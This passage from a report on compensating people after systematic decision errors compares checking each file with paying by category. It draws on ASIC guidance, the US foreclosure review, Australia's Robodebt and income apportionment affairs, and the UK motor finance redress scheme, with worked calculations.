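Both routes usually depend on beneficial assumptions, which resolve doubts in the affected person's favour where records are missing or checking would cost too much. Under ASIC's guide, a firm can use them to decide who is covered and how much each person lost. It may use them just to save time, even if its records are good. It must document each assumption and have evidence for it. Where appropriate, it should also tell customers it made an assumption, so that they can question the result.

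ASIC says a financial firm must make assumptions in the customer's favour if it has broken its duty to keep records and has reasonable grounds to suspect a loss. ASIC generally prefers this to asking customers for proof, which counts against the supplier's idea of requesting 20,000 sets of bank statements. If some people are overpaid as a result, the firm should take into account what it saved by not reviewing their files.

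In one of the guide's invented examples, a lender requires business borrowers to insure the life of a key person. For ten years it may have failed to pass on letters from the insurers, so some borrowers may have kept paying premiums after repaying the loan. The insurers may no longer have the old figures, so the lender assumes that each customer's latest premium was the highest they ever paid, and refunds that amount for every year affected. A customer who paid $400, $450 and $500 would get $1,500 back instead of $1,350. This works if premiums rose over time, but it would underpay somebody who reduced their cover in the final year.

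Not every convenient assumption is beneficial. In another example, an advice firm with incomplete records assumes that clients who never complained were satisfied, and ASIC rejects this. ASIC also considers averages suitable only in limited circumstances, such as when losses vary little. Yet it approves of an insurer that refunds the average premium for years in which the insurer knows who was affected but not what they paid. Customers with expensive policies could still get back less than they paid. The insurer could reduce that risk by refunding a higher figure, such as one that would fully repay nine customers in ten.

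An organisation can test an assumption on people whose true losses it already knows. The supplier has full records for 15,000 wrong refusals, with an average loss of £180. It can pretend those records are missing, apply the £180 payment, and count how many people would get less than they lost. It should do this separately for each group whose losses might differ.

Suppose 12,000 of these customers have gas heating and lost £150 on average, while 3,000 have electric heating and lost £300 on average. The set sum might underpay a quarter of the first group and 85% of the second, even though it matches the average loss across both groups. The supplier could fix this by setting a higher sum for homes with electric heating. If it checks 59 randomly chosen customers from a group and the payment covers each one's loss in full, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the group would be underpaid.

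The supplier should also test the payment on the 120 wrong refusals in its sample, because the refusals with missing records date from just after winter, when losses may have been larger.

### How the US foreclosure review ended

The US foreclosure review began as an attempt to check files and ended in payments by category. Regulators originally gave the mortgage servicers 120 days to finish, according to testimony in *Outsourcing Accountability?* (2013), a Senate Banking Committee hearing record. Two of the consulting firms had expected to bring in between $5 million and $8 million. By August 2012, GAO reports, the consultants had cost a total of $1.7 billion. They expected to charge at least $2 billion more, and OCC expected the work to take at least another one or two years. With more than 739,000 file reviews planned, the cost was heading for about $5,000 a file.

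In January 2013, regulators announced agreements with 13 servicers to stop the reviews and pay borrowers instead. Two more servicers followed later that year. The 15 servicers agreed to pay $3.9 billion in cash to about 4.4 million borrowers and to provide $6 billion in other help, such as easier loan terms. The $6 billion overstates the additional help, because most of the servicers that GAO interviewed expected to reach their share through work they were already doing.

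The Federal Reserve's *Independent Foreclosure Review Final Report* (2019) explains that borrowers got the cash whether or not a servicer's error had harmed them, and that they kept their right to sue. For nearly all of them, the servicer chose the payment category from data in its computer systems. The 11 categories were ranked roughly by how serious an error would have been, and each borrower went into the highest one that applied.

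Military borrowers whom the law protected from foreclosure received the most, $125,000 plus any lost equity in their home. The 29% of borrowers who had asked for easier loan terms and been approved received $300 or $500. More than half of all borrowers were to get $300, according to American Banker's *Democrats Chide Regulators Over Failed Independent Foreclosure Review*. People who had requested a review generally received twice as much as others in the same category, because regulators felt these people had been led to expect one. This rewarded people for asking, whether or not they had suffered more harm.

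Servicers could still have consultants check the files in the top two categories, and 12 of the 13 in the January agreements did so for at least some of those files. The cost test suggests they did so because a $5,000 review can easily pay for itself when the payment in question is $125,000, though not when it is $300.

Paying by category gave similar borrowers different amounts. GAO gives the example of a military borrower who lost their home but whose special legal protections were not breached. One servicer, which did no file reviews, would pay this borrower $125,000. A second, which checked the file and had good data, would pay $300. A third, which checked the file but lacked reliable data for the lower categories, would pay $3,000. When data were missing, borrowers were moved to a higher-paying category, an assumption in their favor that affected about 74% of borrowers at one servicer.

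The payments were much faster than the reviews. The paying agent issued 89% of the cheques in April 2013, three months after the first agreements. By the end of the initial distribution, borrowers had cashed about 3.9 million cheques worth more than $3.5 billion, or nearly 91% of the money available, according to the Federal Reserve.

### How regulators arrived at $3.9 billion

The regulators negotiated the sum without knowing how many borrowers the servicers had harmed. OCC estimated that finishing the reviews would cost the servicers about $2.9 billion, made up of $2 billion in fees and $859 million that they had set aside, or were assumed to have set aside, for borrowers. It used this figure to judge what the servicers might be willing to pay. OCC also estimated that compensation would come to $1.2 billion if 6.5% of borrowers had suffered financial harm, the rate in the files completed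 by then. It applied one servicer's preliminary figures to all the others to estimate how many borrowers belonged in each payment category.

OCC did not test how much these estimates depended on its assumptions, so GAO did:

| Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.6% of borrowers harmed (the lowest rate GAO tested) | $0.3 billion in compensation |
| 4.8% harmed (the median) | $1.0 billion in compensation |
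| 6.5% harmed (OCC's assumption) | $1.2 billion in compensation |
| 23.9% harmed (the highest rate at any servicer) | $3.7 billion in compensation |
| Reviews take another 13 months | $3.3 billion in fees and reserves |
| Reviews take another 24 months | $5.4 billion in fees and reserves |

GAO concluded that $3.9 billion was generally within a reasonable range. The amount was more than the estimated compensation, even at the highest error rate, but less than the servicers might have spent if the reviews had lasted another two years.

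But comparing totals doesn't show whether the people harmed got enough. If 6.5% of the 4.4 million borrowers were harmed, $1.2 billion split among those 286,000 people would be about $4,200 each. Split among all 4.4 million, $3.9 billion is about $890 each. The harmed borrowers probably got more than that average, since payments were higher in the more serious categories. Still, GAO found that outside the top categories, borrowers who had not requested a review generally received less than they would have for a proven error, so the settlement could have underpaid many harmed borrowers even if its total was generous.

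### The arguments for and against stopping

At the Senate hearing in April 2013, Daniel Stipano of the OCC said that regulators had greatly underestimated the work. A single file could involve hundreds or thousands of decisions, and after more than a year no borrower had received a cheque. Richard Ashton of the Federal Reserve said that a more precise estimate of the error rate would have meant further delay. The regulators also argued that borrowers who thought they deserved more could still go to court.

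Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the regulators could not set a fair total without knowing how often the servicers had broken the law. Stipano conceded that the 6.5% rate was not a statistically valid estimate for all borrowers, though he thought the roughly 100,000 completed files had some value. Warren also pointed out that the regulators had evidence about individual foreclosures but had not decided whether to share it with the homeowners, who would need it to sue.

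Later disclosures supported Warren's doubts about the rate. Naked Capitalism's *“Independent” Foreclosure Review Error Rate Vastly Higher Than Previously Admitted* quotes a press report that a consultant had found financial harm in 21% of a sample of 4,800 loans at PNC Bank. The losses also varied. According to Better Markets' *Big Banks Erred Widely Troubled Mortgages US Regulator Confirms*, more than half of the errors involved administrative flaws and improper fees, but at least 9% were wrongful refusals of easier loan terms that would have prevented a foreclosure. A payment of a few hundred dollars might cover an improper fee but would not compensate someone for losing a home.

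Borrowers had little chance to correct a bad result. The letter with the cheque said that the payment was final and they could not appeal. It did not name their category, and GAO found that even the staff answering borrowers' calls did not have that information. The right to sue was of little use to someone with a modest claim and no access to the evidence.

The regulators had good reason to stop reviews that cost thousands of dollars a file. Speed is a weaker excuse for not knowing the error rate, because a random sample of 1,068 borrowers would have been enough to estimate it to within three percentage points, and the consultants completed nearly a hundred times that many files. With a sound estimate, regulators could have set total payments according to the likely harm and found out which categories needed more.

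Two servicers handled this differently. EverBank had already finished its first round of reviews when it settled. Borrowers whose files contained an error got the compensation due for it, with a minimum of $1,050, and the 78% whose files nobody had reviewed got a flat $1,050. EverBank paid more than the general formula would have required for its share of borrowers, but it was not due to send the money until 2014. OneWest, with about 192,000 eligible borrowers, was the only servicer to complete its review.

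### Which route to choose, and how to combine them

The best route depends mainly on the cohort:

| Feature of the cohort | Favours checking each file | Favours a category payment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong decisions | Low | High |
| Losses | Large or very unequal | Small and similar |
| Evidence | Cheap to get and likely to settle the case | Missing, or slow to collect |
| Effect of waiting | Slight | Serious, for instance because people are in debt |
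| Effect of paying someone by mistake | Another person loses, as in child support | Only the organisation bears the cost |

Because cohorts differ, an organisation can often do better by checking some and paying others without checks. In the supplier's stratified sample, 45% of refusals were wrong among the 12,000 customers who paid by direct debit, and 7.5% among the other 8,000. By the cost test, checking is cheaper than paying everyone if a check costs less than £99 in the first group or £166.50 in the second. If a check costs £120, the cheapest plan is to pay all the direct debit customers and check the others, at a total cost of about £3.23 million, compared with £3.48 million for checking everyone and £3.6 million for paying everyone. If fewer than 72% of the checks in the second group gave clear answers, it would be cheaper to pay that whole group too.

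This would be hard on the 600 or so wrongly refused customers in the second group, who would have to find old statements while others got their money automatically. The supplier can make it easier by requesting the statements for them and by not rejecting anyone just because they don't reply.

An organisation can also combine the two methods, choosing between them by the amount at stake for each person. In one of ASIC's examples, a firm that charged incorrect fees refunds everyone whose fees were below a set amount without checking their files, and reviews the rest individually. This suits cases where the organisation knows what each person paid but not whether the charge was right. The organisation avoids spending more on reviewing a small claim than the claim is worth, and any overpayments are small.

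A category payment can also come with a right to individual review. The supplier could send each direct debit customer £180 straight away and invite anyone who lost more to ask for a review, which should never reduce the payment. If 5% of the 12,000 customers asked, the reviews would cost £72,000 at £120 each, plus any extra money the supplier owed.

The right to ask for a review does not justify a low payment, because many people who have lost more will never ask. The supplier should record the result of each review by group. If most of the customers with electric heating who ask for a review have lost more than £180, the supplier should check a random sample of the others in that group. If the customers in the sample were underpaid too, it should send all the others a top-up.

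## Cancelling every decision, or making the rule lawful afterwards

So far the supplier has tried to work out which of its refusals were wrong. An organisation can avoid much of that work by cancelling every decision in which it used the mistaken rule. A government can also pass a law that treats past decisions made under an unlawful rule as lawful, which is called retrospective validation. The Australian government has used both approaches for Services Australia, the agency that pays welfare benefits. In both Robodebt and the income apportionment affair, the agency had counted people's earnings in fortnights when they hadn't earned them, but the government cancelled the debts in Robodebt and validated the method in the income apportionment affair.

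### How averaging created false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, while the tax office records income over longer periods, often a whole year. In a simplified version of the benefit formula, a person receives $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. Suppose someone works for half the year, earning $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claiming nothing. In the other 13 fortnights, this person has no work, truthfully reports no earnings and correctly receives $500 each time.

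The employer's tax record shows $26,000 for the year, or $1,000 a fortnight averaged over 26 fortnights. Earnings of $1,000 would reduce the benefit by (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = $450, to $50. The agency therefore concludes that it overpaid $450 in each of the 13 fortnights without work, and it demands $5,850 from somebody who owes nothing. Michigan's software made the same mistake with quarterly wages.

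Manthorpe (2021), who was then the Commonwealth Ombudsman, explains in *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* that the agency had long used averaging as a last resort. Each year, staff had investigated about 20,000 of the riskiest mismatches between tax records and reported earnings, and they could ask employers for missing details. Under the programme that began in 2015, the agency set out to review every mismatch since 2010–11. In most cases it stopped asking employers and left people to explain the mismatch themselves through an online system. If they sent nothing, or only some of their payslips, the agency now normally filled the gaps with averages.

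### The warnings and the end of averaging

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, examined how officials set aside concerns about legality before the Cabinet adopted the scheme. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it for almost three more years.

The Ombudsman's office investigated in 2017 and found problems with fairness, transparency and the online system. The agency accepted all eight of its recommendations, which covered areas such as letters, staff training and help for vulnerable people. The agency could carry them out and still keep averaging. In April 2019 the office reported significant progress.

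On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone. Eight days later, in a case brought by a benefit recipient named Amato, the Federal Court declared that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that Amato owed a debt. The government had consented to the orders, which settled only Amato's case, but the reasoning applied to anyone whose debt was based on the same kind of evidence.

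On 29 May 2020 the government promised to refund everything people had repaid on debts based wholly or partly on averaging, including interest and recovery fees. The agency would also reduce any remaining balance to zero. At that point the government counted about 470,000 debts, held by about 373,000 people, and expected to refund A$721 million.

Some of these people had probably been overpaid. To prove it, the agency would have needed payslips for particular fortnights up to a decade earlier, and cancelling the debts spared everyone that search. The cancellation did not rule out a new debt for the same period if the agency later found better evidence. Manthorpe criticised the agency for not making this clear to people who thought the matter was over.

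### How the agency found the averaged debts

Even to cancel the debts, Services Australia had to know which ones involved averaging. Its computer system did not mark them, so staff had to examine each debt by hand. They started with debts where the recorded earnings were identical in at least 90% of consecutive fortnights, because real casual earnings are rarely that regular. They then examined debts with some identical fortnights, followed by those with none.

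In February 2020 the agency widened its search to include debts raised before the online system opened and others that the first search had missed. It found more than 97,000 additional averaged debts. By August the total had reached 525,648, so the first search had left out nearly a fifth of the averaged debts. Averaged debts made up about 70% of all debts raised under the programme.

The agency checked 45,000 of its staff's classifications. In June 2020 it estimated that it might still miss between 2,000 and 6,000 averaged debts, though Manthorpe could not tell how it had reached that range. By October it had found 113. The accounting firm KPMG considered the process reasonable given the limits of the data, but noted that the agency had accepted a high remaining risk of errors. Staff recorded the category they chose for each debt but not their reasons, which made the result harder to challenge.

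Manthorpe thought the agency handled the refunds mostly efficiently. Manthorpe's main criticism was that the agency kept collecting each debt until somebody classified it, even though it knew that many of the debts had no legal basis. The agency replied that its system could not freeze one type of debt without freezing a person's other debts too. Manthorpe thought temporarily pausing some valid debts would have done much less harm. Between November and May, the agency also sent people no direct explanation of what it was doing.

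Freezing a debt did not remove all its effects. *Supplementary submission by the Commonwealth Ombudsman* (Manthorpe, 2020) describes a person who had a job offer but no money for petrol to get to the job. The agency repeatedly refused them an advance on their benefit because they had a debt on file, which turned out to be an averaged one.

Cancelling every debt in the programme would have avoided the sorting, but it would also have wiped out about 225,000 debts for which the agency had other evidence. The supplier doesn't face this choice, because it already has a list of all 80,000 refusals.

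### People who got no refund

The refunds did not cover debts that the agency had calculated from payslips or bank statements, even if it had first used averaging and then recalculated after the person sent in evidence. Somebody who never replied could therefore get everything back, while somebody who spent days finding old payslips still had to pay the corrected amount. That is defensible if the corrected amount was right, but Klapdor points out in *Miscalculation*, a paper from Australia's Parliamentary Library, that the agency probably used income apportionment, another unlawful method, to calculate many of these amounts.

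About 1,400 people had appealed to a tribunal against averaged debts. The agency at first told staff that any of them who had not won completely would get no refund, because it could not change a tribunal's decision. Manthorpe objected that the tribunal had ruled before the government changed its position, and that people should not be worse off for having appealed. When Manthorpe reported in April 2021, the agency was still looking for a solution.

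The government also chose 1 July 2015, when the programme began, as the earliest date for refunds, although averaging was much older. In small samples of earlier compliance work, the agency found that 17% of cases from 2009 and 24% from 2011 had led to averaged debts, though it did not explain how it had drawn the samples. Manthorpe recommended that the agency check for averaging whenever somebody with an older debt asked for a review, and refund any averaged debts it found, but people would still have to know to ask.

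Services Australia paid most of the refunds quickly. By 3 September 2020 it had finished processing refunds for about 356,570 people and had returned $620.4 million, which it described as 86% of refunds. According to its *Robodebt refunds*, it had paid most of the money by November 2020, and in January 2025 it still owed refunds to a very small number of people whose contact or bank details it did not have.

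### What the first class action added

A class action began on 20 November 2019, the day after the government announced the end of averaging. The government settled a year later, agreeing to pay $112 million, including legal costs, without admitting liability. The Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021.

Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* explains how the agency divided the money in September 2022. Each eligible person who had registered got simple interest for every day they had been without the money they repaid. The agency shared out the remainder in proportion to that interest. The payments therefore compensated people for the time they had been without their money, but not for other effects of the debt. A later settlement covered about 125,000 people, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

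Reports of the first settlement's value range from $112 million to about $1.8 billion because they count different things:

| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $112 million | The new money in the settlement, before legal costs |
| $721 million | The refunds the government expected to make in May 2020 |
| $751 million | The court's later figure for what the government had collected, from about 381,000 people |
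| About $1.2 billion | The $112 million, about $720 million in refunds and $398 million in unpaid debts that the government agreed to drop |
| $1.76 billion | The court's figure for all the unlawful debts, paid or unpaid, claimed from about 433,000 people |

The class action itself added $112 million, because the government had promised the refunds six months before it settled. That averages at most $294 for each of the 381,000 people who had paid something. The highest reported values of the settlement also include the $1.76 billion.

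### A smaller error in far more cases

Income apportionment involved shorter periods. Before December 2020, people on benefits reported what they had earned in each benefit fortnight. A payslip often covered different dates and did not show which days the person had worked. Services Australia then spread the pay evenly over the payslip period, even if this moved earnings from one benefit fortnight into another. The law did not allow this unless the person had regular hours and pay.

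Anderson (2023), in *Lessons in lawfulness*, gives the example of a casual worker whose payslip shows $1,400 for 14 days that straddle two benefit fortnights. The worker earned $1,120 in the first fortnight and $280 in the second. The agency assumes the worker earned $100 a day, or $700 in each fortnight.

Under the simplified benefit described above, earnings of $1,120 reduce the first payment to zero, and earnings of $280 reduce the second to $410. If the agency averages the earnings to $700 a fortnight, both payments would be $200, or $400 in total, and the agency would claim an overpayment of $10. The mistake can also favour the recipient. Somebody who earned $200 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should get $450 and then $500, but if the agency spreads the $200 over both, neither payment falls.

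Klapdor works through a similar case under the real rules of March 2020. The jobseeker's correct benefit for two fortnights is $526.50. Apportioning the earnings reduces it to $463.80, so a review would produce a debt of $62.70, about 12% of the correct benefit.

Anderson also distinguishes the two affairs by what officials knew. The agencies knew that Robodebt needed changes to the law, but they began and continued it without them. Their misreading of the law on apportionment was sincere, though it lasted about 30 years.

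### Almost three years to a public finding

A senator questioned the method at a hearing on 29 October 2020. In February 2021 a tribunal sent two debts back for recalculation, and in March the agencies first asked outside lawyers for advice. In July the agencies began to pause reviews of debts that might be affected.

From about March 2021, people complained to the Ombudsman's office about the delays. The office looked into individual complaints for almost two years before Services Australia explained the legal problem behind them, in early 2023. Anderson published the finding that the method was unlawful on 2 August 2023. That December, Anderson reported that by August, reviews the agency aimed to finish in 49 days had been waiting an average of 427 days.

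In October 2023, three years after the senator's question, the agency paused recovery of the debts it knew were affected. It found more in April 2024. By November 2024 it had paused recovery for 100,360 people and reviews or appeals for 11,451, according to Klapdor. It was also holding about 90,000 possible debts it had not yet decided.

### What the samples could show

In July 2023 the head of the Department of Social Services, which is responsible for welfare policy, asked for a random sample of 1,000 to 2,000 old debts. Neither the department nor the agency explained to Anderson how they had chosen that size. Sampling began in late August. Klapdor, drawing on documents released under freedom of information law, reports that apportionment had affected most of the sampled records that involved employment income. Only a small proportion could be recalculated, and most of those debts went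 down. In a few cases the government owed the person money.

A random sample of 1,000 or more debts gives a good estimate of the share affected, but it is much less useful for estimating how much people lost, because staff can work that out only in the few cases with enough evidence. If they could recalculate one debt in 20, a sample of 2,000 would yield only 100 results. Those 100 debts might not be typical, because they would belong to people whose payslips had survived and would probably be newer than most.

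The government first estimated that apportionment might have affected 5.3 million debts worth $4.3 billion. The Department of Social Services' *Resolution of Income Apportionment*, a summary of the policy's expected effects, raises this to about 5.5 million debts worth $4.4 billion, held by about 3 million people. The $4.4 billion includes any part of the debts that people really owed. The average debt is $800, but ministers give a median of $330 in the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision*, so a minority of large debts must account for much of the total.

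Staff have to examine each debt to tell whether apportionment affected it. If that took three hours per debt, including any recalculation, 5.5 million debts would take 16.5 million hours, or about five years for 2,000 officials.

### The law of December 2025

The government chose to validate the decisions. The central provision of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* declares that no decision about earnings from July 1991 to 6 December 2020 is, or ever was, invalid "merely because" the agency apportioned income. The Act took effect on 5 December 2025.

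The word "merely" limits the effect. If the agency apportioned somebody's wages and also counted them twice, the person can still challenge the debt because of the double counting. The Act expressly leaves Robodebt's averaging unlawful. It also preserves existing claims under the general law, which is law developed by judges rather than statute. People with such claims may sue as if Parliament had never passed the Act, but only in the Federal Court or the High Court.

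The Act also sets out how officials must treat old earnings in any new decision or review. If they can identify the benefit fortnight in which a person earned the money, they count it there. If they know only the payslip period, they apportion the money across that period. If they know neither, they count it in the fortnight in which the person received it. A person who asks for a review and has detailed payslips may therefore still get an accurate recalculation.

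Parliament cancelled small sums outright. From 20 March 2026, the Act waived amounts under $250 that the agency had on record but had not yet claimed, except for childcare subsidies. It also raised to $250 the limit below which officials must waive a debt.

Meanwhile, the courts were deciding how the agency should have calculated these debts. Matthew Chaplin had received youth allowance in 2014–15 while working at a grocery store, and the payslips did not show which days Chaplin had worked. Chaplin argued that officials could not count income at all if they didn't know when a person had earned it (Dino, 2026, *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth allowance debt case*). The Federal Court rejected this argument in July 2025. The High Court unanimously dismissed a further appeal in June 2026, holding that income with unknown earning dates counts in the fortnight when officials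 can establish that the person received it (High Court of Australia, 2026, *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor*).

There was therefore a lawful way to recalculate many of the debts before Parliament acted. The argument for validation is that recalculation would have taken a lot of work and most people would have gained little from it.

### Payments of up to $600

The Act also set up a compensation scheme. Under Services Australia's *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme*, people can claim a payment for each eligible debt. For debts below $200, the payment equals the debt. It is $200 for debts from $200 to $1,999, $400 for debts up to $4,999, and $600 for larger debts.

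| Size of debt | Payment | Payment as a share of the debt |
|---|---|---|
| $150 | $150 | 100% |
| $330 (the median) | $200 | 61% |
| $1,999 | $200 | 10% |
| $2,000 | $400 | 20% |
| $5,000 | $600 | 12% |
| $20,000 | $600 | 3% |

Somebody who repaid a $5,000 debt affected by apportionment can get a payment of $600, which does not cancel the debt. Somebody who had repaid a $5,000 Robodebt got the $5,000 back, and could get interest through the class action.

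Applications to the Department of Social Services' *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme* opened on 30 January 2026 and close on 29 January 2027, with an extra year allowed if special circumstances prevented somebody from applying. Only people who apply can receive a payment, and anyone who accepts one gives up the right to sue over the agency's use of apportionment. Services Australia describes this waiver as applying to the debt in question, but the Act covers any claim arising from the method. A person with several debts might therefore want legal advice before accepting a payment for one of them.

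By 4 September 2026, Services Australia had begun writing to applicants with its decisions. Its page about the scheme doesn't include the number of applications or payments, so it isn't yet possible to judge how many of the 3 million people the scheme will reach.

### The government's case for validation

The Department of Social Services emphasises that the debts are 19 years old on average. People have fully repaid 97% of them. Recalculating them would reopen matters that most people had put behind them and take thousands of officials away from current claims for years. The department also argues that apportionment was a reasonable way to estimate entitlement, because it relied on evidence such as a person's payslips.

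The two affairs differ on this last point. A Robodebt could be based on only an annual income total, whereas in apportionment the agency usually knew what someone had earned over a few weeks and was unsure how to divide it between fortnights. Many people with apportionment debts had been overpaid by close to the amount the agency claimed. Refunding every debt could cost $4.4 billion, and much of that would be money that people really owed.

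Without validation, people could still have challenged the old debts one at a time. The department had about 160,000 debts on hold, and the people who owed them could not tell whether they would have to pay. Recalculation could also have increased some debts, as Anderson had warned.

### The objections

The government was a party to these disputes, and it changed the law in its own favour when Parliament declared the results of the agency's mistake valid. It treats benefit recipients' mistakes less generously. When Chaplin mistakenly reported pay after tax instead of before tax, the agency raised a debt to recover the difference.

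An agency that expects Parliament to validate its rule afterwards may also have less reason to take early doubts about the rule's lawfulness seriously. Five years passed between the senator's question and the Act, and in that time more payslips presumably disappeared, which would have strengthened the argument from old records. The delay explains only part of the problem, since the average debt would already have been about 14 years old in 2020.

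The payment depends on the size of the debt, so the agency does not have to estimate how much of the debt was wrong. A person with an $8,000 debt gets $600 whether apportionment added $3,000 to it, made no difference or reduced it. People with the smallest debts do better, because they get a full refund, which covers any overcharge apart from interest.

Some people fall outside the scheme. Its main rule requires a debt, so someone who was underpaid because of apportionment but never had a debt gets nothing. It also covers only debts for periods that include at least one day after 19 September 2003, although the Act validates decisions about earnings back to 1991. People found guilty of fraud can't claim for the debts involved. Services Australia reasons that a miscalculated debt doesn't change a person's intent, though it accepts that people can appeal against the conviction or sentence.

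The government had options between recalculating every decision and validating them all. In December 2023, Anderson suggested that the agencies consider waiving debts on a large scale. If the 3% of debts that people have not fully repaid are of average size, waiving them would cost at most about $130 million. Anderson recognised that this alone would be unfair to people who had already paid, so the government would have needed to pay them as well. It could have based those payments on the typical overcharge for different kinds of work and benefit, estimated from recalculated cases, though the shortage of usable records would have made the estimates rough.

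The argument against recalculating 5.5 million debts is convincing. It does not by itself justify validation, because the government could have made category payments without declaring the old decisions lawful. Validation added certainty, mostly for the government, and the payments that came with it are only loosely related to what people lost. Legal Aid NSW's *Statement on calculating social security debts* (2026) still describes the result of apportionment as a large number of unlawful debts. Dino reports that the organisation wants a six-year limit on recovering welfare debts. That would stop the agency from pursuing debts so old that neither side has the records to check them.

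### What a company can do, and what only a legislature can

A private company has some of these options but cannot change the law. A public agency can cancel a debt only if the law gives it the power. In Robodebt, Services Australia relied on an existing power to review decisions and set them aside.

| Option | Company | Public agency | Legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel every affected decision | Yes, at its own expense | If it has the legal power | Yes |
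| Pay people who agree to drop their claims | Yes | If it has authority to spend the money | Can create and fund a scheme |
| Change the rule for future cases | Yes, by changing its terms | Within the existing law | Yes |
| Declare past decisions lawful | No | No | Yes, within constitutional limits |
| Remove claims without people's consent | No | No | Yes, within constitutional limits |

A court can also approve a class-action settlement that binds people who did not take part, usually after giving them a chance to opt out.

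The supplier could change its contract tomorrow so that one missed payment rules out a refund, but this would not affect the requests it refused last spring. It could cancel all 80,000 refusals, but unlike people whose debts are cancelled, these customers would still be waiting for an answer. To put things right this way, the supplier would also have to approve every request, at a cost of £14.4 million. It has found about £2.7 million of wrong refusals in its complete files and estimates another £1.1 million among the rest, so nearly three-quarters of the money would go to people it was right to refuse.

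Cancelling everything would make more sense if the supplier's agent had been charging customers a fee that the contract didn't allow. Every charge would be wrong, and the supplier could refund them all from its billing records without deciding any case again.

The supplier could also copy the Australian scheme by offering customers a modest sum in return for a promise not to sue. Customers who don't know what they lost can't judge whether the offer is fair, so the supplier should at least tell them how it calculated the sum and what they would be giving up. If it is only paying the £180 it should have paid already, it has no good reason to ask for the promise.

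## Calculating what each person is owed

If the supplier wrongly refused somebody £180 a year ago, paying £180 today would leave them worse off than a correct decision would have done, because they have spent a year without the money. Redress usually aims at restoration, which means putting the person where a correct decision would have left them. As a formula:

amount owed = correct outcome − actual outcome + interest for the time without the money

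The correct outcome is what the person would have received under the correct rule. The actual outcome is what they did receive, including anything the organisation has paid them since. The formula leaves out further harm, such as distress or a debt that the refusal caused.

### One refund with simple interest

On 12 June, the supplier's agent refused £180 to a customer with two missed payments. Suppose a correct decision would have put the money in the customer's account that day. The customer complained, and 90 days after the refusal the supplier paid £30 towards the refund. On 12 June the following year, it paid the rest of what it owed.

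With simple interest, the supplier pays interest on the missing money but not on earlier interest:

interest = sum outstanding × yearly rate × days ÷ 365

At 8% a year, £180 earns £3.55 in interest over 90 days, and the remaining £150 earns £9.04 over 275 days. The supplier therefore owes £150 plus £12.59 in interest, or £162.59. It can deduct the £30 it has already paid because that money was part of the refund. If it had paid the £30 as an apology for a long wait on the telephone, it would still owe the full £180 plus £14.40 in interest.

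Tax can change how much a person is owed. In the UK, a refund of a customer's own money is generally not taxable, but the interest usually is, so the supplier should show the two amounts separately. Tax matters more when redress replaces taxable income. Someone who should have received £2,000 a year for five years may pay more tax on £10,000 in a single year than on the instalments. To restore that person fully, the organisation would have to add the difference.

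### A formula for millions of car loans

The supplier can do this sum because it knows what a correct decision was worth. In the UK motor finance affair, millions of car buyers might have paid less interest if they had understood how the dealer was earning money from their loan, but no record shows what rate each would have got.

Buyers often borrow through the car dealer, who acts as a broker and receives a commission from the lender. Under a discretionary commission arrangement, the dealer could adjust the buyer's interest rate and earned more if the rate was higher. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, banned these arrangements from January 2021. According to the FCA's *Respondent's Grounds of Response*, a court filing, about 61% of motor finance agreements between April 2007 and the ban involved one. Lenders had closed 30,000 complaints about undisclosed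 commission by June 2023 and rejected 99% of the complaints they received.

In March 2026 the FCA set up a redress scheme for agreements made between 6 April 2007 and 1 November 2024. The FCA (2026) estimates that 12.1 million agreements qualify. If three-quarters of eligible customers take part, it estimates that lenders will pay £7.5 billion, an average of £829 per agreement. The FCA legally split the scheme in two at 1 April 2014 so that a successful challenge to its power over the earlier years need not delay payments for the later ones.

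An agreement can qualify if the customer wasn't properly told about at least one of three arrangements:

- a discretionary commission arrangement
- a high commission, meaning at least 39% of the total cost of the credit and 10% of the loan
- a contractual tie that gave one lender exclusivity or the right of first refusal, unless the lender can prove that its links with the manufacturer and dealer were visible.

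A customer gets nothing if they paid no interest, or if the commission was no more than £150 (£120 before April 2014). A discretionary arrangement doesn't count if the dealer charged the lowest rate available under it. In some cases, a lender can also avoid paying by proving that the customer could not have found a better deal through the same dealer.

### Full repayment and the hybrid remedy

In about 90,000 cases, the lender has to repay the whole commission with interest. The commission in these cases was at least 50% of the cost of the credit and at least 22.5% of the loan, and the lender had an undisclosed tie or discretionary arrangement with the dealer. They resemble the case of a buyer named Johnson, in which the Supreme Court found in August 2025 that the lender's relationship with the buyer was unfair.

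Everyone else who qualifies gets the average of the commission and their estimated loss, with interest on both. The FCA calls this the hybrid remedy. The lender estimates the loss by working out what the customer would have paid at a lower annual percentage rate (APR), which is the yearly cost of a loan including compulsory charges.

The FCA describes the reduction in the APR as 17% of the customer's own rate for agreements from April 2014 and 21% for earlier ones. Under the FCA's *CONRED 5.4 Fourth and fifth steps* (2026), which covers the later period, the lender multiplies the APR by 0.83, so a rate of 10% becomes 8.3%. The multiplier for the earlier period is 0.79, according to the FCA's *Motor Finance Commission Consumer Redress Scheme (2007-2014) Instrument 2026* (2026). The FCA's court filing also gives these multipliers, but it refers to the reductions as 17 and 21 "percentage points".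 A programmer who took that wording literally would reduce a 10% rate to −7%.

Suppose a buyer borrowed £10,000 over four years at 10%. The standard repayment formula gives a monthly payment of £253.63, compared with £245.54 at 8.3%. The difference of about £8.09 a month adds up to an estimated loss of £388. If the commission was £600, the hybrid remedy is (£600 + £388) ÷ 2 = £494 before interest.

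### Where the 17% and 21% came from

The FCA compared the APRs on loans with discretionary commission with those on loans where the dealer received a flat fee. It estimated from 2017 to 2021 data that the average loss equalled 17% of the APR. It then applied that figure to every agreement from April 2014 onwards, including the relatively few that had no discretionary commission but involved a high commission or a tie.

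The figure of 21% is more of a judgement. Lenders told the FCA that they had little data from before 2014, and the FCA decided that collecting it would delay payments without necessarily improving the estimate. But it had reasons to think that losses had been greater. In a briefing for analysts, the FCA (2026) gives these average rates:

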